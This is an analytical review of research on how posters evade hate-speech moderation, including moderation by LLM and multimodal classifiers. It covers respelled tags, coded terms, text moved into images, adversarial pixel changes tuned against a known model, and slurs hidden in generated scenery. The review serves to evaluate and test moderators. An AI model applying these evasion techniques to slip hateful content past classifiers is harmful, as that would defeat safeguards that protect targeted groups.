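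Kruk, Marchini and colleagues (2024), in *Silent Signals, Loud Impact*, tested whether LLMs can tell coded uses of dog whistles from innocent ones. To collect real examples, they took a published glossary of 340 dog whistles and searched Reddit and US Congressional speeches for more than 1,000 forms of these expressions. They found about 7.1 million passages, many of which used the words innocently.

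Their first test had 100 sentences. Fifty contained a dog whistle, 25 used one of the same words innocently, and 25 contained no such word. Each model received a definition of "dog whistle" and had to say whether the sentence contained one, identify it and explain its coded meaning. For comparison, 62 paid online workers did the same task, choosing terms and definitions from lists. These are the accuracy scores:

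| | Dog whistle present? | Which expression? | What does it mean? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online workers | 66.8% | 49.0% | 47.3% |
| GPT-4, no examples in the prompt | 85.0% | 59.8% | 54.6% |
| GPT-4, with examples | 86.6% | 71.1% | 67.0% |
| Gemini, with examples | 86.7% | 75.5% | 73.5% |

The scores in the first column are less impressive when compared with what a word filter would score. A filter containing the glossary's expressions would flag all 50 dog whistles and the 25 innocent uses, and leave the other 25 sentences alone, so it would be right on 75 of the 100 sentences. GPT-4 without examples did only ten points better, and the workers did worse than the filter.

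The last column needs a similar check. If a model gets credit for correctly saying that an innocent sentence contains no dog whistle, one that always answers "no" scores 50%. GPT-4 scored only slightly higher, at 54.6%. It often correctly flagged a sentence as suspicious without identifying the dog whistle, and sometimes picked out a provocative phrase that wasn't one.

The models beat the online workers, but those workers weren't the dog whistles' intended audience. Kruk and colleagues say future work should compare models with experts. Someone who spends hours a day on the relevant forums might do better still.

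LLMs did much better at an easier task. The researchers told each model a word's coded meaning and gave it about ten sentences containing the word, some coded and some innocent. The test covered 13 words and 124 sentences. GPT-4 answered three times, and the researchers kept only the answers that didn't change. 95.7% of the sentences it consistently called coded were in fact coded. Discarding uncertain cases raises precision but lowers recall. A platform can't discard them, because it has to decide what to do with every post.

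Kruk and colleagues then applied the procedure to 100,000 of the passages from their search and obtained 16,550 examples, which make up the Silent Signals dataset. They checked 400 by hand and found that 85.3% were correct, about ten points below the result on the small test. The glossary caused some of the errors. For instance, it defines "terrorist" as an anti-Muslim dog whistle, but a Reddit user had applied the term to liberals who support LGBTQ+ rights. Counting such new meanings as correct raises the figure to 89.4%.

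Most of the remaining errors involved passages that referred to a coded meaning without endorsing it. In one, a member of Congress warned that Muslims feared a war against Islam. Moderators make a similar mistake when they flag people who quote hate to condemn it, so a test of coded hate should include posts like these.

A rough estimate from the dataset suggests that blocking every glossary word would remove more innocent posts than coded ones, at least in places like these. GPT-4 identified 16,550 of the 100,000 passages as coded and was right about roughly 14,100 of them (85.3%). It must have missed others. If it found half of the coded passages, about 28% of the 100,000 were coded, and the other 72% used the words innocently. Coded uses would be the majority only if GPT-4 had found fewer than about 28% of the coded passages.

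### Finding new codes for antisemitism

A moderator with a glossary of coded terms will still encounter codes that aren't in it. *Uncovering coded antisemitism online takes both human expertise and AI automation* (The Conversation, 2026), by three researchers at American University in Washington, describes how their team began with 46 open and coded terms from an American Jewish Committee glossary. Researchers trained in the history of antisemitic ideas then identified 24 more, so more than a third of the resulting 70 terms were missing from the glossary.

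The team also built an app to find new terms automatically. It first picks out words that are frequent in a post but rare on the platform as a whole, then compares each word's context with the contexts of known antisemitic terms. On our imaginary platform, "kettles" would pass the first step if there were a sudden run of posts about them, and would pass the second if the surrounding words resembled those in posts about "turnips".

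A resemblance like this makes a word worth checking but doesn't prove that it is hateful, because posts by people who condemn or study antisemitism contain many of the same surrounding words. The article reports that the app has found both explicit and coded terms, but not how many of its suggestions were wrong, so readers can't tell how well it determines a term's meaning. The researchers say that machines can't understand slang or context without human help. One of their examples is "globalist", which can mean someone who favours international planning but can also be an antisemitic code word.

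There is also little evidence on the newest LLMs. Blue Square Alliance Against Hate's *Testing Next-Generation AI to Better Detect Antisemitism* notes that several academic studies have examined older models such as BERT, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the advocacy group has begun its own tests of newer ones. Nobody seems to have published Silent Signals test results for models as recent as GPT-6 Sol. GPT-4's difficulty in explaining dog whistles in 2024 may therefore be weak evidence about the best current moderators.

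A coded post isn't necessarily an attempt to evade software. Kikkisetti, Mustafa and colleagues point out in *Coded Term Discovery for Online Hate Speech Detection* that groups use codes to create a sense of belonging as well as to avoid detection. Politicians used dog whistles long before automated moderation existed. A platform still needs to catch hateful uses, but it can't treat the number of coded posts as a measure of how many people are responding to its moderator.

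### How far the frequencies can be trusted

Real posts can show which disguises people prefer, but the counts also depend on how researchers searched. Racist dog whistles are the most common kind in both Silent Signals and the glossary used to find its posts, so Kruk and colleagues warn that the dataset's proportions may not match actual use.

Counting the same terms over time is safer. In Silent Signals, anti-vaccine dog whistles on Reddit peaked in 2021, after Covid vaccines became available, as one would expect if the counts followed real use. A fall in the count is harder to interpret. If "kettles" disappears from a forum, its members may have stopped insulting cyclists or may have switched to a word that nobody has added to the list. Samples from before and after a ban can help show which happened if the researchers also look for new terms.

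Testers can roughly estimate how many codes a list leaves out by having two teams search independently. Suppose one team finds 60 codes, the other finds 50, and 30 appear on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's codes. If it also found half of all codes, there are about 100 in total, and the two teams together have missed 20. The true number is probably higher, because if a code is obscure enough for one team to miss, the other is likely to miss it too.

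Any such list also goes out of date. The American University team describes how a few influential people introduce a term and their communities then adopt or drop it. "Cultural Marxism" spread into wider use, while a term from a conspiracy theory about Covid vaccines soon disappeared. A test that still includes the second term gives a moderator credit for catching something hardly anyone writes.

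Publishing a glossary of coded terms helps moderators learn them, but it also lets posters switch to other words. A moderator may therefore score higher on the published terms while getting worse at catching the terms posters now use. A fairer test would use terms collected after the moderator's training data ends and keep them private until the test is over.

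## How communities changed their wording after bans and warnings

A collection of posts with disguised wording rarely shows whether moderation caused the disguise. To find out, researchers need to know when a platform acted and what its users wrote before and after. The best-documented case involves self-harm rather than hate speech. In 2012, Instagram banned hashtags that promoted eating disorders, and the people who used them began to spell them differently.

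This result comes from hashtags, so applying it to hate speech is an inference. People use hashtags to find strangers with the same interest, so a new spelling works only if many people adopt it, while a respelled insult can work if a single reader understands it. Instagram's users also had unusually clear feedback, because they could presumably check a tag by searching for it. Someone whose post disappears often has to guess which word led to its removal.

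### Respelled hashtags on Instagram

Chancellor, Pater and colleagues (2016), in *Thyghgapp*, studied Instagram posts from January 2011 to November 2014. They couldn't search for many of the banned tags, so they started with nine related tags that Instagram still allowed. From those posts, they picked 72 popular tags that promoted eating disorders and used them to collect 6.5 million posts, leaving out posts about recovery.

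Instagram had banned or placed warnings on 17 of the 200 most popular tags in those posts. For each of the 17, the researchers wrote a search pattern that fixed some letters and let the others vary. On our imaginary platform, a pattern that fixes "t", "rn" and "ps" and allows anything in between would find "turnips", "tornips" and "turnyps". After checking the matches by hand, they had 672 variants, about 40 per tag. This method can't find a replacement word like "kettles", so it measures only respelling.

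Posts with a variant tag received more likes and comments than other posts, which suggests that respelling the tag didn't stop the community from finding and understanding them.

Stewart, Chancellor and colleagues (2017), in *#anorexia, #anarexia, #anarexyia*, used the same data to study who adopted the variants. They measured each variant's edit distance, the number of single-character edits between it and the original word. "Turnipz" is one edit from "turnips", and "tvrnypz" is three.

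About 52% of the 2.4 million posts with an original or variant tag contained a variant, and the average share was 13.1 percentage points higher after the ban than before. These figures imply that roughly 40% or more of these posts already contained a "variant" before the ban. Many of those variants were probably not disguises, since two of the three most common one-edit variants are a plural and an adjective formed from the original tag, which people would use even without a ban.

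The change was clearer in variants further from the original. The regressions imply that the odds of a post containing a four-edit variant multiplied six- to eightfold each year, while one-edit variants became slightly less common. Stewart and colleagues call this a shift toward deeper variation.

But edit distance is a poor measure of how well a word is disguised. Several of the most common three- and four-edit variants just add "123" or "123" and an underscore to an original tag. On our imaginary platform, "turnips123" would be three edits from "turnips", and even a simple word filter would catch it. If these tags account for much of the increase, the community mostly copied one or two successful tags rather than inventing increasingly elaborate spellings.

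### Newcomers and returning users

Stewart and colleagues found that in a moderated community on Instagram, the odds of using a disguised variant rose over time for the community as a whole but fell the longer each member stayed. Their estimates imply that a typical member's odds fell by about 11% a year. Members who joined a year later had odds about 32% higher than earlier members at the same stage.

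The increase therefore came from turnover, as new accounts used more variants when they joined and then gradually returned to ordinary spelling. Accounts active for ten weeks or more were only about 4% more likely to use variants than short-lived ones.

Stewart and colleagues suggest three explanations. Newcomers may use extreme spellings to prove that they belong, or to claim a tag as their own. Or the apparent newcomers may be people whose earlier accounts Instagram had banned. The last explanation would change what the study shows about evasion, because the same people would be adapting after a sanction, and their "new" accounts would hide it. Only Instagram could check, for instance by linking accounts that used the same phone.

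A community can also seem to have adapted when some of its members have simply left. Suppose a forum has 1,000 members, of whom 300 write "turnipz" and 700 write "turnips". The forum bans "turnips", and 500 of the 700 stop posting. The share of members writing "turnipz" rises from 30% to 60%, even though nobody has changed their spelling. A before-and-after comparison therefore needs to follow individual accounts as well as the overall share.

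Chancellor and colleagues collected the posts they studied in late 2014, so their data lacked anything that Instagram or its users had already deleted. If Instagram removed more posts with the original tags than with variants, the surviving posts would also exaggerate the shift to variants.

### Twitter as a comparison

To check whether the change would have happened without the ban, Stewart and colleagues looked at Twitter, which had no restrictions on these tags. In a sample of 4,043 tweets containing an original or variant tag, 15% contained a variant, and only 23 tweets contained a variant more than one edit away from the original. This supports the view that the more heavily altered variants were a response to Instagram's ban. It also gives a rough idea of how much tags vary when there is no ban to evade.

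The share on Twitter changed by 3.4 percentage points after the date of Instagram's ban, a change that wasn't statistically significant. The reported test statistic implies a margin of error of about four points, so a rise on Twitter as large as Instagram's 13.1 points is unlikely. The paper doesn't make clear whether Twitter's share rose or fell. Subtracting Twitter's change from Instagram's leaves an estimated effect of about 10 points if Twitter's share rose and about 17 if it fell.

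This subtraction assumes that variant use would have changed equally on both platforms without the ban (the "parallel trends" assumption). Researchers usually check this by comparing the trends before the event. Here they had only about three months to compare, because the Twitter sample begins in January 2012 and the ban took effect around the start of April. Instagram never gave the exact date. The two platforms also had different users, with a somewhat higher share of women on Instagram in 2014.

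### Sound-alikes on Weibo

*Tweeting Under Pressure* (Chen, Zhang and Wilson, 2013) provides better evidence on how quickly wording changes. It followed discussions on Sina Weibo, a Chinese social network, while censors were deleting posts. The data came from 280,000 users over 44 days, according to a digest of censorship research by Lantern. Users replaced censored terms with abbreviations, English words, sound-alikes, look-alikes and newly coined words. These substitutes appeared in 11 of 37 trending topics, mostly the heavily censored ones, and no topic had more than five.

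Lantern reports that substitutes began to spread within hours of the first deletions, and in some topics before them. This early adoption makes it harder to tell whether the deletions caused the substitutes to spread. Users who expect a topic to be censored may disguise it in advance, so data from before the deletions may already include part of the response to censorship. But some of the early substitutes may have been jokes or shorthand that became useful once the deletions started.

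Censorship didn't seem to drive people away. Northeastern University quotes Chen as saying that the researchers "observed no chilling effect" and that censored topics had more active users. But Lantern reports only a weak correlation, 0.198, between the share of a topic's posts that censors deleted and the number of people posting about it. Popularity may also have led to censorship, since censors have more reason to intervene in popular topics. The finding makes it less likely that substitutes became common only because people who didn't use them left, but the people posting at the end of a topic may not be the ones who started it.

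Weibo's censors were removing political discussion, so their effect on users may not match how people who post hate respond to moderation. People who post hate may also respond to other events. A WIRED article reposted by Quiziosity (2020) cites a Vice report that some white supremacist groups began using an everyday word in place of racial slurs after the death of Ahmaud Arbery, a Black man shot while out running. Anyone who compared the timing of this new code with the latest change in moderation could easily have attributed it to the wrong cause.

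### Warnings shown before a post appears

Experiments with warnings avoid many of these problems. The platform decides at random who sees a warning, and researchers can compare each person's text immediately before and after it. But a warning is much milder than a ban.

OpenWeb, a company that runs comment sections for news sites, tested such a warning with about 50,000 users between May and July 2020, as Simon describes in *OpenWeb tests the impact of "nudges" in online discussions*. When the moderation system, which used Perspective API among other tools, was about to reject a comment or send it for review, it first prompted the user to reword it. Users had one chance to reword each comment. If they posted the comment anyway, it went through moderation as usual.

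*Reconsidering Tweets* (Katsaros, Yang and Fratamico, 2021) describes a larger trial that Twitter ran in early 2021. It included about 219,000 people who tried to send an offensive reply in English. Half saw a prompt asking whether they wanted to review the reply, with buttons to send, edit or delete it. Unlike OpenWeb's users, they could publish the original text simply by pressing "Tweet".

The table also includes OpenWeb's follow-up, reported in Lang's *Quality on the Open Web is on the Rise Thanks to “Nudges”*, which covers 1.9 million comments on 41 publishers' sites. The last two rows, calculated from the published shares, break down the edits.

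| Response to the warning | OpenWeb, 2020 | OpenWeb, January 2021 | Twitter, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posted unchanged | 36% | 30% | 69% |
| Resubmitted by another route | 18% | 16% | Not reported |
| Gave up | 12% | 21% | 9% |
| Edited | 34% | 33% | 22% |
| Edited to soften the text | About 18% | Not reported | About 8% |
| Edited to disguise the text | About 8–9% | Not reported | About 4% |

OpenWeb's *Can machines change human behavior?* (2020) is the source of the softening figure for the first OpenWeb trial. It reports that 45% of those who edited their comments removed or replaced the toxic part, and 8% rewrote the whole comment. Some of these edits did not soften the comment much. One of OpenWeb's examples of a rewritten comment still tells someone that they're headed to hell.

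According to the WIRED article, about a quarter of users who edited their comments changed the spelling or spacing of an offensive word to get past the filter. OpenWeb's own account lists this behaviour but doesn't say how common it was. OpenWeb sells the warning system and classified the edits itself, so independent figures would be more convincing.

Katsaros and colleagues classified 100 edited tweets from the first week. In 37, the user had removed swearing or another attack. In 18, the user had disguised an offensive word, for example with asterisks. Another 23 had no meaningful change, 9 used an abbreviation, 9 swapped one attack for another and 3 added a new attack. Because the sample was small, the 18% has a margin of error of about 7.5 points. Users could therefore have disguised words in about 2% to 6% of all warned tweets, including those left unedited.

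Even that may overstate evasion. Many people write swear words with asterisks to be polite, and Twitter's users didn't need to evade a filter, because they could send the original. OpenWeb's users had more reason to try evasion, since an unchanged comment would probably be rejected. This could explain why disguise was about twice as common there, but the two companies also had different users and classified edits differently.

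### When a disguise counts as better behaviour

Both companies measured success partly with the same kind of software that triggered the warning. OpenWeb reports that 54% of the people who edited their comment made it "immediately permissible", meaning that the system published it or sent it to a human moderator instead of rejecting it. A comment that got through because its writer put spaces between the letters of an insult would count toward that 54%.

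On Twitter, users in the group that saw the prompt sent 6.4% fewer offensive replies, as judged by Twitter's algorithm. Disguises made in response to a prompt would explain only about a fifth of this fall, even if every disguised tweet fooled the algorithm. Each user in that group triggered about 1.9 prompts on average and disguised about 4% of the prompted tweets, or 0.08 tweets per user, while offensive replies fell by 0.40 per user.

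Disguise is harder to rule out in later tweets. Users who had seen the prompt were less likely to write further tweets that would trigger it, and the gap grew to 12.9% for those who wrote five. Katsaros and colleagues interpret this as a lasting improvement in behaviour, but users who had learned to write "t u r n i p s" from the start would produce the same result. Having people label a sample of later replies from both groups would help separate these explanations.

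Lang similarly concludes that OpenWeb's users were learning over time. On the sites in the original trial, the share of users who edited their comments after a warning rose between May 2020 and January 2021, as did the share of comments successfully published. But the company doesn't report how often users disguised their wording over this period, so they may partly have been learning to get past the filter.

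### Estimating how many people adapt after a block

The 4% and 8–9% are probably too low for a platform that blocks posts outright, because most people in these trials could ignore the warning. In the first OpenWeb trial, 46% of users gave up or edited, including the 8.5% who disguised their text. If the users who posted or resubmitted the same text had been blocked, and had then given up or edited in the same proportions as the others, about 18% of all users would have disguised their text. The same calculation gives about 13% for Twitter.

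These are rough guesses, since the people who ignored the warning may have been more determined than the rest. Twitter users were most likely to edit or cancel a tweet the first time they saw the prompt, and became more likely to send the tweet unchanged each time it reappeared. If Twitter had blocked the tweets instead, the same people might have become more persistent or given up.

The share of posters who disguise their wording could be even higher for hate speech. Someone who swears in an argument can remove the swear word and still make their point, but someone whose point is that cyclists are inferior can't soften it much without abandoning it. Polite messages may have little effect on such people. Gaskell's *Are Nudges Effective At Promoting Prosocial Behavior Online?* describes an experiment with over 4,000 Americans in which none of seven types of message reduced hate speech. The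 experiment didn't measure disguised wording, so it can't be used to estimate that share.

A test designer must also decide whether to count users or posts. In the Twitter trial, 63% of users wrote only one tweet that qualified for a prompt, while the 8% who wrote five or more produced about a third of those tweets. If those frequent posters are the ones who learn to disguise their words, a small share of users could produce a large share of the evasive posts.

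How quickly people change their wording depends on whether they invent a disguise or copy one. A commenter who sees a warning can, alone and in seconds, put spaces inside a word. On Weibo, substitutes spread through a topic within hours, and on Instagram, the deeper variants were still becoming more common two years after the ban. A test that simulates each poster separately captures the commenter's change. To capture the changes on Weibo and Instagram, it has to let posters copy wording that has worked for someone else, and run again months later with the wording that has become common by then.

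It is less certain how many versions a test should include. Weibo's topics had at most five substitutes each over 44 days, while Instagram's tags had about 40 variants each, including plurals and typing errors, over nearly four years. All of these posters were responding to tag bans, censors or older classifiers. They would have less reason to write "t u r n i p s" if an LLM moderator recognised it. No comparable trial with such a moderator seems to have appeared by October 2026.

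## Hateful text placed in images and memes

All the tests so far give the moderator text, but a poster can also put a sentence in a picture. On our imaginary platform, someone whose post was removed could upload an image of the words "All cyclists are turnips". A moderator that reads only typed text would not see the sentence. If other software extracts the words from the image first, the moderator's accuracy depends on how well that software reads them.

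Memes, which are pictures with a short caption, create a different problem because the picture and caption can be harmless separately but insulting together. For example, the caption "The cycling club on its morning outing" on a photo of a field of turnips calls the cyclists turnips. Perfect text recognition wouldn't help, because the caption contains no insult.

### How a multimodal moderator handles a meme

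A multimodal moderator judges text and images together. Designs vary, but most have these four steps:

1. **Text recognition.** Software finds any writing in the image and converts it to text, a process called optical character recognition (OCR). It may skip tiny or decorated letters, or misread them. Since "rn" looks like "m" in many fonts, it might return "tumips" for a correctly spelled "turnips". The moderator may then miss the insult because of a misspelling that nobody typed.
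2. **Image encoding.** A neural network converts the picture into lists of numbers that reflect its contents. It may capture the main scene but lose a word worked into the background. If it fails to register that the photo shows turnips, the moderator will also miss the cycling-club meme.
3. **Combination.** The moderator merges what it has learned from the text and the image. If it judges the two separately, it will probably miss an insult that neither contains alone.
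4. **Decision.** The moderator gives a score or a verdict. It can still miss either kind of post here if it has read the words and recognised the turnips but misapplies the platform's rule.

A vision-language model (an LLM that also accepts images) often has no separate OCR step. It receives the encoded picture with the caption and the policy, so a tester who sees only a wrong verdict can't tell which step failed.

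Averaging a caption score and an image score is the simplest way to combine the two, but it can't work in general. Suppose a second insulting meme puts the caption "Fresh from the farm shop" over a photo of cyclists. Swapping the two memes' photos makes both harmless. The insulting pair and the harmless pair use the same captions and photos, so the averaged scores in each pair add up to the same total. No threshold can therefore have both insults above it and both harmless memes below it.

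### The Hateful Memes Challenge

*The Hateful Memes Challenge* (Kiela, Firooz and colleagues, 2020) describes a dataset that Facebook built around swaps like these. The researchers started with more than a million images from public social media groups in the United States. They removed memes containing slurs, because those are hateful whatever the picture shows, and annotators rebuilt the rest with licensed stock photos. For each hateful meme, the annotators looked for a different photo or caption that would make it harmless.

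One of the paper's examples puts the caption "love the way you smell today" over a photo of a skunk, which makes the meme mean but not hateful. The same caption over a photo of roses is a compliment. A moderator that reads only the caption has to judge both versions the same way, so it gets one of them wrong.

The dataset has 10,000 memes, and half of the 1,000 in the test set are hateful. Most of the hateful ones depend on the combination of caption and picture. These are the accuracy scores, where guessing would get 50%:

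| Who or what judged the memes | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Trained annotators | 84.7% |
| VisualBERT, trained first on captioned photos | 69.5% |
| Average of a caption score and an image score | 63.2% |
| BERT, caption only | 62.8% |
| Best model using the image only | 52.7% |

Averaging was barely better than reading the caption alone, as we would expect from the swap argument. VisualBERT, which processes the words and parts of the picture together, did better but was well below human accuracy.

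Facebook also ran a competition with a new test set of 2,000 memes. The winner, Zhu (2020), reported an AUROC of 0.845 in *Enhance Multimodal Transformer With External Label And In-Domain Pretrain*, meaning the system scored a random hateful meme higher than a random harmless one about 84.5% of the time. The competition's website, DrivenData's *Hateful Memes*, gives the accuracy of the top five entries as 70–75%, compared with under 65% for the best earlier model. But that model has an accuracy of 69.5% on the original test set in Kiela and colleagues' table, so the improvement may have been smaller than the website suggests.

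*A Multimodal Framework for the Detection of Hateful Memes* (2020) reports that the new test set also included harmless variants chosen because VisualBERT misclassified them. The test therefore depended partly on one model's verdicts. Because these variants were harmless, they tested for false alarms, not missed hate.

The Hateful Memes Challenge is now mainly of historical interest because its scores predate current vision-language models. It also measured only whether models could combine a caption with a picture. Kiela and colleagues supplied each caption as text, so the challenge didn't test OCR, and they removed the slurs that a poster might want to hide in an image. *More Than Sum of Its Parts* (2026) introduces a dataset that labels the text, the image and the pair separately, so a tester can count the hateful pairs that a model misses when the text and image are each harmless alone.

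### Memes altered by fixed rules

In *HateProof*, Aggarwal, Mathew and colleagues (2023) tested what happens when people degrade a meme with ordinary image-editing tools. They ran Google's OCR on every altered meme, so errors in reading the caption affected the results. They fixed all nine changes in advance and did not tune any of them against a particular moderator.

The researchers altered the test sets of Hateful Memes, HarMeme (on Covid and American politics) and MAMI (on misogyny). The table shows how many percentage points VisualBERT's macro-F1 fell. A negative number means the score rose.

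| Change | MAMI (85.0 on originals) | Hateful Memes (60.9) | HarMeme (75.6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The word "LOVE" added in tiny letters | 0.5 | −0.6 | −2.9 |
| Text blurred | 1.5 | 0.7 | 9.4 |
| Black and white specks on the text | 0.8 | 0.4 | 2.2 |
| A few specks on the whole image | 3.6 | 1.2 | 3.7 |
| Many specks on the whole image | 5.5 | 2.7 | 12.0 |
| Newspaper-style dots | 8.6 | 3.8 | 7.5 |
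| Pixels slightly scrambled | 1.5 | 1.8 | 11.5 |
| Pixels heavily scrambled | 4.2 | 6.7 | 28.2 |
| "LOVE" and specks together | 6.4 | 3.1 | 5.4 |

The paper's abstract gives the largest drop as about 10%, but heavy scrambling lowered VisualBERT's score on HarMeme by 28.2 points, to about 47%. A classifier that called every meme harmless would score only slightly lower, about 42%, if the test set had the same share of hate as the whole dataset (26%).

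The small drops on Hateful Memes are weak evidence that VisualBERT is robust, because it scored only 60.9% on the unaltered memes. Guessing would score about 50% on a balanced test set, so the score could fall only about 11 points before reaching chance.

Adding "love" to typed text fooled Perspective in Gröndahl and colleagues' experiments, but adding it to images had almost no effect here. Adding "CARESS" instead gave the same results. The most likely explanation is that the letters, only five pixels high, were too small for the OCR software to read. If so, this result is weak evidence about whether a legible "love" would fool the moderator.

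Changes to the whole image generally did more damage than changes to the text alone. Speckling or scrambling the whole image also affects any text in it, so these results don't separate the effects on OCR from those on image encoding. Recording the extracted text before and after each change would have helped separate them. Aggarwal and colleagues say the altered memes keep their message but don't report checking this with readers, an omission that matters most for heavy scrambling.

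### Memes altered with knowledge of the model

Evtimov, Howes and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Evaluation of Multimodal Models under Realistic Gray Box Assumptions*, compared random changes with tuned ones. They used Hateful Memes and counted only memes that a model had originally classified correctly. In the tuned attacks, a program calculated small changes to the pixels that would push a model towards the wrong answer. These are the shares of verdicts that changed:

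| What the attacker has | Verdicts changed |
|---|---|
| Nothing (random noise) | 5–8% |
| Public image classifiers built for other tasks | 12–17% |
| The training data, used to build a similar model | 44% |
| The public object detector that the model relies on | 45% |
| The model itself | 98% |

The random noise was as strong as the tuned changes, so the difference between 5–8% and 98% comes from knowing which pixels to change. As with random word changes in text, a test that only adds noise would make these models look far more robust than they are.

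Attackers who had only the training data could change up to 73% of a model's correct classifications by altering both the picture and the text. But all of these rates include harmless memes that the attacks caused models to flag, so they don't measure the share of hateful memes that got through. The models were also fairly weak, with accuracies of 60–70% before the attacks.

### Slurs and symbols hidden in scenery

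Image generators have since made a new kind of disguise easy to produce. For example, the roofs and shadows in a generated picture of a village street can form a word that people see when they step back or shrink the picture. In *Hate in Plain Sight*, Qu, Yang and colleagues (2025) hid 23 slurs or other hateful terms and 39 images of hate symbols this way. They combined each of these 62 messages with 30 scenes to make 1,860 pictures.

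Three members of the research team judged whether the message in each picture was recognisable, and they accepted 1,571 pictures. They could see the message straight away in 1,031 of these but had to blur or shrink the other 540 first. They knew which messages to look for, so ordinary viewers would probably notice fewer.

The researchers then tested six moderation classifiers and nine vision-language models. They also submitted the 62 messages as plain images, with no scenery. The table gives the share that some of these systems flagged, averaged over three prompts for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.

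| Moderator | Plain terms | Hidden terms | Plain symbols | Hidden symbols |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's moderation service | 4.3% | 0.8% | 2.6% | 1.0% |
| Google's SafeSearch | 0% | 1.0% | 15.4% | 1.8% |
| Microsoft's multimodal service | 21.7% | 0.2% | 43.6% | 0.2% |
| Q16, an open classifier | 69.6% | 20.9% | 84.6% | 24.5% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 2.3% | 100% | 3.2% |
| Gemini 2 | 87.0% | 3.0% | 89.7% | 4.3% |

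GPT-4o flagged every plain message but almost none of the hidden ones, so unfamiliarity with the terms or symbols doesn't explain its failures. When Qu and colleagues asked the vision-language models what was hidden in similar pictures containing only a digit, no model identified more than 10% of the digits.

The researchers blame image encoding. CLIP, an encoder used in several of the open models, represented pictures of the same scene similarly whatever message they contained. The team couldn't inspect the commercial models this way, but another result points to the same cause. When they removed distracting detail by blurring the pictures and increasing the contrast, GPT-4o's detection rate rose from about 3% to 70%, so it could evidently recognise many of the messages.

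These tests used only hateful images, so Q16's better results may partly reflect a greater tendency to flag images in general. The 70% figure also doesn't measure how many harmless images GPT-4o would flag after blurring.

The columns for plain messages are the most relevant to someone who only wants to turn a blocked word into a picture. OpenAI's service flagged one of the 23 plain terms, and Google's flagged none. The researchers could use only the OpenAI service's overall verdict because it gave no separate hate result for these images. The OpenAI service's score for hateful text therefore doesn't show how it treats the same words in a picture.

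### Evasive adverts on shopping sites

The hidden messages were made in a laboratory, but *EVADE-Bench* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) contains images that Chinese sellers had used in online shops. The posts contain forbidden claims about products, such as that a supplement increases height, rather than hate speech. Sellers hide the claims by misspelling words, cropping or distorting images, or only hinting at a claim.

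The benchmark has 13,961 images and 2,833 texts. Each model receives the relevant rules and must list every category of violation or indicate that there is none. "Full accuracy" counts only answers with exactly the right categories, while "partial accuracy" counts any answer with at least one right category.

Under rules specific to each type of product, GPT-4o scored 27.0% full accuracy and 58.5% partial accuracy on images, and Claude 3.7 scored 23.4% and 58.8%. Human experts scored 51.4% and 69.2%, so even they often disagreed with the benchmark's labels.

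Much of the models' low full accuracy seems to come from overlapping categories rather than the sellers' disguises. When Xu and colleagues merged the overlapping rules into one set, GPT-4o's full accuracy on the same images rose to 58.1%. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest partial accuracy with the merged rules, at 70.6%. The scores also can't be used to estimate accuracy on a shopping site, because the researchers had removed every item on which all their screening models gave the same answer.

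EVADE-Bench helps show where in the process a moderator fails. The researchers classified 100 of GPT-4o's errors. The model failed to read covered or deformed text in only four cases. In another 13, it failed to deal with information that the seller had deliberately left out or altered. In 79, it detected the relevant content but either didn't find the rule that applied or misunderstood that rule.

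Better text recognition would therefore have fixed few of GPT-4o's errors on this benchmark. But the share of errors caused by distorted text depends on how many images contain it, just as the share caused by misspelling did in Hartmann and colleagues' audit. People who post hate speech might also rely more on distorted text than these sellers did.

Xu and colleagues also split the task between two models. GPT-4o described each image, and GPT-4.1 applied the rules to the description without seeing the image. Full accuracy rose from 29.1% to 32.8%, which again suggests that applying the rules was part of the difficulty, although the gain is small. This design is risky for moderation because the second model can't use anything the description leaves out.

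### Memes with the posts around them

A meme's meaning can also depend on the post it accompanies. *Is AI Ready for Multimodal Hate Speech Detection?* (Xing, Chai and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 2,455 real memes from X, Weibo and 4chan, 1,318 of them hateful. The researchers ran each model on each meme alone and then with the text of its post.

| Model | Precision, meme alone | Recall, meme alone | Precision, with post | Recall, with post |
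|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 | 92.8% | 41.7% | 86.4% | 59.9% |
| GPT-4o | 94.2% | 80.1% | 83.7% | 89.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 91.8% | 82.9% | 87.1% | 86.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 91.2% | 90.7% | 86.6% | 88.5% |

Xing and colleagues conclude that models struggle to use the posts. This fits the results on the harder task of naming the kind of hate, where most models got worse with the post. The results are more mixed for deciding whether a meme is hateful at all. With the post, three of these four models caught more hate but raised more false alarms, so a platform that cared mainly about recall might still prefer to include it.

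Gemini 3 did especially badly on Weibo, where its recall was 16.9% even with the post, although everything it flagged was hateful. It applied the hateful label sparingly, and a different prompt might have changed the balance between recall and precision.

Qwen2.5-VL-7B's first place is weak evidence that it is the best moderator, because it was one of the three models that labelled the memes. The researchers accepted labels automatically when the models largely agreed. Three graduates then reviewed every example, but they could only accept or reject it. If they rejected labels that Qwen2.5-VL-7B had got wrong, they also removed memes that would have lowered its score.

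The benchmark can't measure how well people hide text from OCR, either. Xing and colleagues used OCR software to select the memes and dropped every image in which it found no text, so the dataset excludes memes whose text the software couldn't detect.

### When a poster can change medium

No published test seems to let an evader change a picture after a moderator's verdict and try again. Evtimov and colleagues tuned their pictures using calculations on a model rather than successive verdicts from a platform. The evidence on images is therefore mostly static. It is also out of date for the most capable models, since the newest model in these studies is Gemini 3, released in November 2025.

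Text-only tests count an attack as a failure when the moderator catches every version of the sentence, but a real poster could then post a screenshot of it. Suppose a platform's text moderator catches 95% of hateful sentences in any spelling, and its image moderator catches 22% of the same sentences in pictures, about the rate at which Microsoft's service flagged plain terms. If the two results are independent, a poster who makes a picture after each block will succeed with about 79% of sentences (5% plus 78% of the remaining 95%), so the 95% figure is accurate for the text moderator but greatly overstates how much hate the platform stops.

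Adding OCR helps a platform catch hateful text in images, but the platform will still catch less of it than in typed posts. If the OCR software recovers 80% of hateful sentences in images and the text moderator catches 95% of those, the platform catches 76%. The real figure could be lower, because a poster can combine a misspelling that the moderator barely recognises with lettering that makes the OCR software garble it further. Testing the OCR software on correctly spelled words and the text moderator on neatly typed misspellings would miss this combination.

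A poster can also split an insult between text and image, for example by typing "All cyclists are" and attaching a photo of turnips. The text moderator receives only an unfinished sentence, and OCR finds no writing in the photo. A text-only test can't include this post, because the typed part isn't hateful.

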